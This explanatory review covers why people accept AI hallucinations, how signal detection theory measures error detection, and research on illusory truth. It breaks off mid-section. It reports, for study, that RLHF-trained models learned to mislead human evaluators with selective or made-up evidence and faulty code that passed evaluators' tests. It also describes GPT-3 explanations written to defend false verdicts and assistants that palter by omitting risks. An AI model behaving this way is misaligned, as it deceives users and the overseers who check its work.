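# Why people accept false statements written by AI, and how the detection of errors can be measured

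## What counts as a misleading AI statement, and what does it take to detect one?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a hallucination is a fluent statement by an AI system that is false or does not match its source, and that arose without anyone intending to deceive. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, have produced hallucinations for as long as the public has used them, and they still do. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking several chatbots about claims then circulating online, and it counted 39 major errors in the first five months. The harm a hallucination does depends a good deal on whether readers reject it or believe it and pass it on. Psychologists were studying how people judge sentences true or false long before chatbots existed, and much of what we can say about readers of AI text rests on that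 work.

In 2025, journalists at several European public broadcasters asked chatbots "Who is the Pope?" ChatGPT answered "Francis" to Finland's Yle, and the Dutch outlets NOS and NPO got the same answer from Copilot and Gemini, according to RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025). Francis had already died, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The question was part of a test by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists graded more than 3,000 answers and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them.

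To reject "Francis", a reader has to pay attention to the name and find something to check it against, such as a memory of the funeral and the conclave, or a newspaper. The reader then has to compare the two, decide whether a mismatch is the chatbot's error or a slip of memory, and respond, for example by correcting the sentence or refusing to use it. Error detection, which means judging a false statement to be false, requires all of these steps to go right. *The Psychology of Falsehood* (Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar sequence in automated fact-checking software, which picks out a claim worth checking, retrieves evidence and predicts a verdict. The paper matches this sequence to attention, long-term memory and short-term memory in people, but acknowledges that the model of memory it borrows, which dates from 1968, leaves out emotion and bias. The sequence works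 best as a list of tasks, because the mind may well do several of them at once.

Readers can easily miss a false claim that sits beside a correct one, because once they have the right answer to their question, they have little reason to check what comes after it. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. The same answer also included the false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, with links to the kind of fake news article that Full Fact often debunks.

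Readers often cannot recall the fact that would expose an error because they never knew it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title. ChatGPT placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek at Harvard in 2005, and Llama at MIT in 2007. All three titles and all three years were wrong. Anyone comparing the answers would see that they conflict, but a reader normally sees only one, and nothing in it looks wrong.

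False statements can get past professional checking. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, came out in May 2026 with quotations that the people quoted had never said. NDTV's *Book About 'AI Truth' Exposed For Containing Fake AI-Hallucinated Quotes* reports that one passage, which Rosenbaum attributed to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, began "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth"; Barrett replied that the passage is not in her book and is also wrong. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counts 26 quotes that did not hold up, after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. By his account, dead links and false reference numbers were easy to spot, while some of the errors that "read cleanly" got through. He is defending himself after the fact, but the explanation is plausible, because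 a dead link prompts the reader to check and a well-written sentence attributed to a real psychologist does not. To catch the Barrett passage, an editor would have had to suspect it and then look in her book.

Readers can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to compare a statement with it. Many people who know that Noah built the ark will answer a question about how many animals Moses took aboard without noticing the wrong name, an error psychologists call the Moses illusion. Readers can also make the wrong decision about a statement, for instance through automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. An editor who doubts a quotation may still leave it in because of a deadline. In each case an observer would see only that a false statement was accepted, although the failures would need quite different remedies.

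### Hallucinations, lies and misleading truths

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and follow earlier taxonomies in separating intrinsic from extrinsic ones. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", for example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the dissertation titles did. A reader can check the number of Ds by looking at the word, but needs a source such as a library catalogue to check a dissertation title.

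Kalai and colleagues also offer an explanation for why the falsehoods are so specific. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that abstains when uncertain. To earn the point, the guess must be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". An exact date is weak evidence that a person looked it up, and much weaker evidence that a chatbot did. Language models also rarely make spelling mistakes, even when they get arbitrary facts such as birthdays wrong, so readers lose one of the usual signs of careless work.

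Disinformation, unlike hallucination, is intended to deceive. *New sources of inaccuracy* (Shao, 2025) defines misinformation as anything that contradicts the best available evidence, and disinformation as the intentional part of it. Its example of a hallucination is an AI summary in Google's search results that presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The story's writer was joking, and Google did not intend to mislead anyone. A common defence against disinformation, asking who is speaking and what they want, therefore doesn't help readers detect a hallucination.

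*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to truth. It compares the probability that a model assigns to a statement with what the model then asserts. A false statement counts as an honest mistake if the assertion tracks that probability, and as indifference if the assertion hardly depends on it. Whether "honest" is the right word for a program is debatable. Readers can't distinguish the two kinds of false statement on the page, and the definition of hallucination given above covers both, since in neither case did a person set out to deceive.

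Some statements mislead although every word is true. Liang and colleagues call this paltering and give the example of an assistant that describes an investment fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. Nandi and colleagues cite an accurate headline about a doctor who died after a second dose of a vaccine, which doesn't give the cause of death. Readers who check each of these sentences against the facts will find nothing to reject. Noticing what is missing is a different and probably harder task, and a test made of true and false sentences cannot measure how well readers do it. The definition of error detection used here therefore excludes paltering. It does include the answer "Francis", which was once true but was false when the chatbots gave it.

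### Truth and authorship

Much of the research called "AI detection" examines whether people can tell if a machine or a person produced a text, not whether they can tell if the text is misleading. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones, and found accuracy mostly near chance. For text, only 2 of 24 estimates had a confidence interval entirely above 50%. This count may somewhat understate people's ability, because Ramos computed the intervals from the number of raters, and several studies had fewer than ten. One study had only two raters, who recognised AI-written personal statements 97% and 99% of the time, yet its interval still extended down to chance.

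Either way, the figures concern authorship and don't show how well people judge truth. Someone who could identify AI writing perfectly, and who rejected all of it and trusted everything else, would reject every correct answer from a chatbot and accept every human mistake. The rule would also have worked badly for Rosenbaum's editors. By his account, he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language but wrote the book himself, so the bad quotations appeared among sentences written by a person.

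### Measuring detection

To measure a fact-checker's skill, we need to know both what share of false statements the checker catches and how often the checker rejects true ones. If one checker catches 70% of false statements and another catches 86%, the second isn't necessarily more skilled, because a checker who rejected every statement would catch 100%.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, combines two rates. H is the share of false statements that a reader rejects, and F is the share of true statements that the reader rejects. A rejected false statement is called a hit, an accepted false statement is a miss, and a rejected true statement is a false alarm.

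The theory assumes that every statement gives the reader some impression of wrongness, stronger on some occasions than on others. Across many true statements these impressions form a bell curve. Across many false ones they form a second bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards. The reader objects whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off. Two numbers then describe him:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

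Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the reader cannot tell false from true at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that he needs a lot of evidence before he objects, a negative c that he objects readily. (Some researchers count "true" as the response of interest instead of "false", which flips the sign of c.)

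Reviewer A rejects 70% of false statements and 10% of true ones, which gives z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.10) = −1.282. The difference between these z-scores is 1.81, and their sum multiplied by −½ is 0.38. Reviewer B rejects 86% of false statements and 23% of true ones.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Reviewer B | 0.86 | 0.23 | 1.82 | −0.17 |

Reviewers A and B are equally good at telling false statements from true ones. B catches more errors only because he objects more readily. A could catch as many by lowering his cut-off, but he would also raise more false alarms. A reviewer with B's hit rate and A's false-alarm rate would be better at this than either of them, with a d′ of 2.36.

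Whether a publisher should prefer reviewer A or B depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 100 of 2,000 statements are false and each reviewer's rates stay the same. A catches 70 errors and wrongly challenges 190 true statements, while B catches 86 and wrongly challenges 437. A judges 89% of all the statements correctly and B 77%, but someone who accepts every statement without reading it gets 95%. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless as a measure of checking when errors are rare. B may still be the better choice if the statements are drug doses and a false alarm takes two minutes to resolve with a reference book.

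The calculation assumes that impressions of wrongness form two equally wide bell curves, which real impressions may not. Researchers also have to adjust a hit rate of exactly 1 or a false-alarm rate of exactly 0, because neither has a finite z. The calculation requires a record of how people responded to both true and false statements, but for Rosenbaum's book there is only a count of misses. Without knowing how many bad quotations the editors caught and how many sound ones they queried, nobody can tell whether they had trouble telling bad quotations from sound ones or were just reluctant to object.

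### What EEG can record

A low d′ shows that a reader separates false statements from true ones poorly, but it does not show which step failed. To study what happens before the reader responds, some researchers use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp while people read. The signal is measured in millionths of a volt and comes mainly from large groups of nerve cells in the cortex that are active together. EEG tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, which suits reading, where a word takes a fraction of a second. However, it locates the activity in the brain only roughly, and blinks and tense muscles add voltages to the recording.

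The brain's response to a single word is usually too small to distinguish from its other activity, so researchers average the responses to many words. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people reading AI-written descriptions one word at a time, divided into stretches that run from 200 milliseconds before each word to 800 milliseconds after it. Activity unrelated to the word is positive in some stretches and negative in others, so averaging mostly cancels it. If it is random, averaging 64 stretches reduces it to an eighth of its original size. What remains is the event-related potential (ERP), the average response to a kind of event, such as a false word. An ERP can show that false and true words evoke different responses on the whole, but further methods are needed to show whether a reader noticed a particular error.

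Researchers name the peaks and troughs of an ERP by their direction and approximate timing. The N400 is a negative deflection about 400 milliseconds after a word. It follows meaningful words and is larger when a word's meaning is unexpected in its context, as "sock" would be in "she stirred her coffee with a sock". Most researchers think it reflects the work of accessing a word's meaning and fitting it into the sentence. The P600 is a positive deflection that begins about 600 milliseconds after a word. It appears when a sentence's grammar forces a reader to reanalyse it, and also after some words that are grammatical but make no sense. Zhu and colleagues summarise it as a sign of late reanalysis and monitoring. These responses correspond only loosely to the steps of detection (the N400 to retrieval and comparison, the P600 to noticing that something is wrong), because being unexpected is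 different from being false. For example, "Francis" had followed the word "Pope" for twelve years, so "Leo" was unexpected on the day his successor took office, even though it was correct.

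## How often do people accept false statements from AI systems?

In experiments published since 2024, people accepted from a quarter to more than four-fifths of the false statements that AI systems gave them. Much of this variation comes from differences in the participants' task. People rejected most of the fake news texts written by language models when they were asked to judge whether the texts were fake, but they adopted most of a chatbot's wrong answers when they used it for help with a problem. Because the researchers needed to know which statements were false, they deliberately made the AI system err or chose questions that it was likely to get wrong. The results therefore show how people respond to an AI system's errors, but can't be used to estimate how often it makes them.

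### Asking a chatbot for help

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first. In the first of three experiments, held at a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others, each with a short rationale.

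People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty, about 14 points below the rate for people working alone. They opened the chat on only 53% of the problems where it was faulty. If an unopened chat had no effect, the faulty chatbot lowered their success rate by about 27 points on the problems where they did open it.

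Once they had opened the chat, participants adopted its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure leaves out problems where participants didn't ask the chatbot anything. Including them lowers the rate to about 42%. Some participants would also have given the chatbot's wrong answer unaided, because it was the one people are already tempted to give. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% avoids both problems, because the study randomized who had a chatbot and when it was wrong.

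Participants who opened the chat rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones. This gives a d′ of 0.62, which means they were poor at telling wrong answers from right ones, and a c of 1.14, which means they needed a lot of evidence before they objected. Both figures pool many people's responses, so they describe the group rather than any individual.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt the wrong answers, and people who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

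Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. The name goes somewhat beyond their data, which consist of answers, confidence ratings and chat use. A participant who checked the chatbot's arithmetic and got it wrong would look the same as one who never checked. Their second experiment, with 485 people, gives the interpretation some support. A limit of 30 seconds per problem cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% when people worked without the chatbot, but it hardly changed how often people adopted the chatbot's wrong answers (74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it). If people without the limit had been using the extra time to check the chatbot's answers, the limit should have had a larger effect on how often they adopted wrong ones.

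Anyone can check the price of the ball with a little arithmetic, but most people can't check the answers to the questions in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) from memory. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Step 3.5 Flash, the language model that supplied the advice, almost always got them wrong. In all five online experiments, which had 3,132 participants in total, people could leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

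When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with access to it answered 9.2% correctly. Some of the people who took the wrong advice would otherwise have answered correctly, so ignorance alone can't explain the gap. Access to the AI also made people far less willing to admit that they didn't know. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 36% of the questions without it and 6% with it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it. Even when people didn't seek advice and the AI's answer simply appeared on the screen, as summaries now do above search results, the share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%.

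Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In the last experiment, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. Those who saw the AI's advice still declined only 7% of the questions. They got 14% right and 79% wrong, losing an average of about 6.5 cents per question. Those who saw no advice lost less than a cent per question, largely because they declined 39%.

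Marcoccia and colleagues included no condition in which the AI was usually right, so their data can't show whether people would have distinguished good advice from bad. They also tested the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Better models make fewer such errors, but the experiments provide no evidence that people are better at rejecting the errors that remain.

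### Judging whether a text is true

People behave differently when asked to look for falsehoods. The research website JudgeGPT shows visitors short news texts written by people or language models. Visitors use one slider to judge whether a person or a machine wrote the text and another to judge whether it is legitimate or fake. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) analysed the first 918 judgements, from 154 participants. The average scores for human and AI texts did not differ significantly on either slider.

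*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, reports 2,438 judgements from 504 participants. Participants were right 58.4% of the time about AI authorship and 68.1% of the time about fake content. Their accuracy on authorship was close to chance, as in most of the studies that Ramos reviewed, but only the figure for fake content concerns error detection.

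Both figures are less precise than they look. Loth and colleagues give no confidence interval for either. The margin of error for the 68.1% is wider than the roughly two percentage points either way it would be if all 2,438 judgements were independent and counted towards that figure. Only some of the texts were fake, and each participant made about five judgements on average, which tend to resemble each other. The participants came mainly from Europe and North America, and Loth and colleagues don't explain how they recruited them. People who volunteer for a test of fake news may well be more alert to it than most readers. The scoring also treated a slider left exactly in the middle as a definite verdict.

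Participants recognised 75.1% of the fake texts written by language models and 65.8% of the legitimate ones. They therefore accepted about a quarter of the false texts and rejected about a third of the true ones. These rates give a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.14, whereas the people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot had a c of 1.14. The JudgeGPT participants were somewhat better at telling true from false. They were also much more willing to object, probably because the second slider prompted them to.

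The two JudgeGPT papers differ on whether familiarity with fake news helps people judge texts. In the first, people who said they were familiar with it judged both authorship and truth more accurately (correlations of 0.35 and 0.29), and the researchers suggested that exposure might work as training. In the second paper's larger sample, the correlations with accuracy were below 0.12. People familiar with fake news were still more inclined to think that a machine had written a text (0.20), but they were hardly better at judging it. The larger sample deserves more weight, and its results are consistent with a change in criterion and little change in sensitivity.

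Loth and colleagues also report that accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% over a participant's first ten texts to 60.9% over texts 21 to 30. They suggest fatigue as the cause but call the result exploratory. The average participant judged about five texts, so few can have reached the thirtieth, and those few may have differed from the other participants from the start.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 American adults on difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Participants had not requested advice and were not looking for fakes. When Theta gave a bare answer, they agreed with it 67.2% of the time if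 it was right and 78.2% of the time if it was wrong. Participants did worse than chance because the wrong answers to these questions sound more likely. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment in which people had the job of checking answers or computer code. It is the only experiment here that used code. The researchers hired 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The freelancers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their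 own test cases.

Each group judged output from a model before and after training that rewarded it for answers people tend to approve. The training barely made the models more accurate, but it made their errors harder to catch. On the reading questions, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before one version of the training and 65.1% after it. With another version the share went from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, the share of faulty ones that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 points, and their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. (Wen and colleagues call an accepted error a false positive, which in the terms used here is a miss.)

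Wen and colleagues used small models that are now well out of date, and they gave evaluators a very short time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which takes most people more than ten minutes to read. The evaluators therefore had to rely on the model's argument or search the passage for a few key lines, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to what an unhurried editor would accept. The comparison before and after training is more reliable, since the time limit was the same in both cases.

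### Which of these rates can be compared

The experiments that recorded responses to both right and wrong AI output allow a rough side-by-side view.

| Study | Task | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right | Performance without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Reasoning problems, after opening the chat | 79.8% | 92.7% | 45.8% correct |
| Kim and colleagues, bare answers | Difficult questions with two options | 78.2% | 67.2% | Under 50% correct in a pilot |
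| Loth and colleagues, AI-written texts | Judging news as legitimate or fake | 24.9% | 65.8% | Does not apply |

Subtracting one row from another would be a mistake because the studies measured different things. Shaw and Nave's rates exclude every problem on which the participant didn't open the chat, while Kim and colleagues showed everyone an answer. Kim and colleagues' questions also had only two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer was right. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, a person could reject the chatbot's claim about the colour of a uniform and still name the wrong colour, so the 9.2% they report can't be converted into an acceptance rate.

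Comparisons within each experiment are much safer, because they hold the task constant and change one thing. None of the experiments asked people to check summaries, where finding an error would require opening the original document, so the rates above may not apply to that task.

### Wording, length and explanations

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and often state them confidently whether or not the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can judge from such text whether an answer is correct. They showed 301 Americans answers from three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o) to exam and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, because the researchers chose many questions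 on which the models' answers were uncertain.

On the exam questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If we pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the chance that a participant had rated the correct one higher was about 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. For the probabilities that the models had assigned to their own answers, which participants never saw, the chance was about 0.75 to 0.78. If impressions follow the bell curves of equal width used in signal detection theory, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the participants and about 1 for the models. The models contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their default wording conveyed very little of it to participants.

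In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the answers. Answers that began "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and answers that began "I am sure" raised it. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a single sentence with no reasons. The longer explanations shifted people's criterion but left their sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, about the same. The success rate on pairs was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference too small to mean much.

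Wording can help people judge a model's answers if it matches the model's uncertainty. The researchers looked only at the trials in the second experiment where the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal probability. On those trials, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, though, because most of them didn't know the subject, so a hedge could give them a reason to doubt an answer without helping them find a better one. Across the exam experiments, when people replaced the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's choice would have been right 39% of the time.

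Kim and colleagues separated explanations from sources (clickable links). The d′ and c values in this table are calculated from their percentages.

| Theta's response | Agreed when wrong | Agreed when right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| With sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| With both | 76.9% | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

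Adding an explanation made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. It raised c by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with or without sources, and changed d′ much less. Sources, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which moved d′ from below zero to slightly above it. Even with sources, participants could barely tell Theta's errors from its correct answers.

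Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had clicked on a source, 24.2% if sources were provided but they hadn't clicked, and 19.5% if no sources were provided. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain all of the difference. The links were also better than many that chatbots supply, since the researchers had confirmed that they were real and relevant. Sources also made participants more confident when Theta was wrong. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.92 without sources and 5.43 with them.

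Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory responses and 83.3% of the consistent ones. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in the responses rather than adding them at random, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. The 69.7% is perhaps the more striking figure, because a reader needed no outside knowledge to reject the Brazil answer, since 213 million is only about half of 430 million.

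The finding also fits what the evaluators in the 2024 experiment told Wen and colleagues. After the training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and with selective or made-up evidence. The models' faulty programs contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for and passed the simple tests that the evaluators wrote. Kim and colleagues did not study training, but their results help explain why more people would accept a wrong answer once its visible flaws are removed.

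In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) examined explanations deliberately written to support a falsehood. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements as true or false, saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. The feedback was either a verdict alone or a verdict with a reason. Wrong verdicts strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more when they came with a reason. Reasons that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing, much as contradictions were for Theta.

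The researchers told GPT-3 which verdict to defend and then kept the best results, so these explanations are not hallucinations as defined here. They show the effect a persuasive false explanation can have, and ordinary errors may have less. The paper also mislabels one of its examples, even though each author checked the explanations independently. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange, but flight recorders are bright orange. If the item went into the experiment with those labels, participants who learned the truth from it were counted as deceived. One such item among 28 trivia statements wouldn't overturn the result, and the headlines are unaffected.

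Danry and colleagues report that neither low trust in AI nor a high score on a test of cognitive reflection reliably protected people from accepting false statements. Shaw and Nave, however, found that people who trusted AI less adopted fewer of its wrong answers. The experiments differ too much to show which result is more typical.

### When people resist AI advice

People generally don't defer to advice. A 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's, when they would do better to move further. The film questions were unusual in that many participants had no opinion to defend. People also reject true statements from AI systems. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected almost a third of Theta's correct answers when it gave neither reasons nor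 sources. JudgeGPT's participants rejected a similar share of the legitimate AI-written texts.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people online. About half received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. Among people who opened the chat, this group rejected 42.3% of wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group. They also adopted right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. Most of the improvement was in telling right answers from wrong ones, since their d′ was much higher (1.22 against 0.31) and their c only somewhat lower (0.81 against 1.00).

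Even with payments and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of the problems when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. Because the experiment combined payments with feedback, it can't show which of them caused the improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback and got a much smaller improvement, which suggests that feedback matters a good deal, though their film questions were also much harder to check than a sum. Feedback was unusually informative in Shaw and Nave's experiment, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time and participants found out at once. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a point of law will meet fewer errors and may never learn which answers were wrong.

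## Why do fluent, familiar and plausible statements seem true?

When people can't check a statement, they tend to believe it more if they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. People rate repeated statements as truer than comparable new ones, even though repetition adds no evidence. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the effect in 1977, using trivia such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". Researchers have since used it to study how a statement can come to seem true without any argument for it.

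A typical experiment has two phases. Participants first read a list of statements while doing a task that doesn't involve judging their truth. Later they rate the truth of a second list, which mixes statements from the first with new ones. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran a large version with 567 people in Britain. From 240 trivia statements, they kept the 128 that people in a pilot study were least certain about. Participants sorted 64 of these into topics such as geography or sports. Immediately afterwards, and again after a day, a week and a month, they rated 16 of the sorted statements and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

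Repeated statements scored 4.52 on average and new ones 4.14. This difference of about 0.4 points is reliable but modest, and the average participant still rated repeated statements well short of true. The effect appeared at all four intervals and shrank as the delay grew. An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) had found no such decline. The effect was 0.48 standard deviations when both phases took place on the same day, 0.43 within a week and 0.48 after longer delays. Henderson and colleagues provide better evidence about delay because they followed the same people over time, whereas the meta-analysis figures come almost entirely from comparing different studies, with different participants and tasks.

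### What repetition changes

Psychologists disagree about why reading a statement twice makes it seem true. People may remember reading it and count that in its favour (recognition), or they may have only a vague sense of having come across it somewhere (familiarity). The most widely accepted explanation is that repetition increases processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or thinking about a statement, and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. People may also remember the content but forget that it came from a list in a psychology experiment, and so credit it to a more reliable source. According to the coherence account, a statement seems true when it fits with what is already in the reader's memory, and the first reading adds some of the connections that make it fit.

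Henderson and colleagues found that the effect of repetition declines over time. This counts against forgetting the source as the main cause, because the effect should then grow. The decline fits recognition, familiarity and fluency equally well, since all three should fade. Recognition is harder to defend as the explanation, because repetition also raises truth ratings for statements that people don't recall having seen.

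Contradictions provide a sharper test of whether fluency alone makes statements seem true. Someone who has read a statement should also find its contradiction easier to read, because the two share most of their concepts, so fluency alone would make the contradiction seem truer than a new statement. Unkelbach and Rom found that people responded faster to contradictions of statements they had read than to new statements, but rated the contradictions as less true. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) discusses this result and extends it with three experiments, involving 1,020 participants, on whether reading one statement affects belief in another that follows from it or conflicts with it. In one pair, the first statement was the false claim that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, and the second was the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia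 disintegrated over Texas in 2003. A reader notices the conflict only by inferring that Columbia had astronauts aboard and that they died.

Mikell and Powell found that reading the first statement in such pairs did affect ratings of the second. They conclude that exposure can change what people believe as well as how easily they read a sentence. They also criticize some of the earlier work because participants had often received no warning that the statements might be false, and so may sensibly have taken them as information.

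Fluency theory also predicts that anything that makes a statement easier to process should make it seem truer. Some experiments have found that clearer print has this effect. But Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, describe the results for visual contrast as mixed, while repetition very reliably makes statements seem truer. One reason may be that repetition does several things besides making a statement easier to read.

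The mixed results weaken the common explanation that people believe chatbots because the prose is fluent. These experiments used trivia, product claims and other short statements rather than chatbots' answers, so applying them to AI is an inference. Repetition can't explain why readers believe an invented dissertation title, since the title is normally new to them. Ease of reading might explain it, but the evidence for that is weaker. Fluency is also relative, as Mikell and Powell note, because a sentence feels easy only by comparison with something harder. A chatbot's right and wrong answers are usually about equally polished, so any effect of polish would probably be on a reader's criterion, not on sensitivity. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted long explanations more, but this isn't clear evidence for fluency either, since long explanations take more work to read.

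Repetition is a more likely cause when a chatbot passes on a falsehood already in circulation. When Gemini gave Full Fact a false claim about King Charles, it included links to fake news articles. Anyone who had already seen one of those articles would have encountered the claim at least once before.

### Whether knowledge protects

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) challenged researchers' long-held assumption that repetition sways people only when they don't know the answer. In their second experiment, participants judged 176 statements as true or false. The statements were split equally among the eight combinations of true or false, about a well-known or little-known fact, and new or repeated from an earlier phase. For example, "The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" was a true statement about a well-known fact, and "Billy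 the Kid's last name is Garrett" was a false statement about a little-known one.

To find out how knowledge and repetition combine, Fazio and colleagues compared two models that treat each answer as the result of a chain of steps (psychologists call these multinomial processing trees). In the knowledge-first model, the reader searches memory and, with probability K, finds the answer and responds correctly. If the search fails, the reader relies on fluency with probability F and says "true". Otherwise the reader guesses, saying "true" with probability G. In the fluency-first model, the first two steps change places, so a reader who relies on fluency never consults memory at all. The probability of calling a false statement true is then:

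Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

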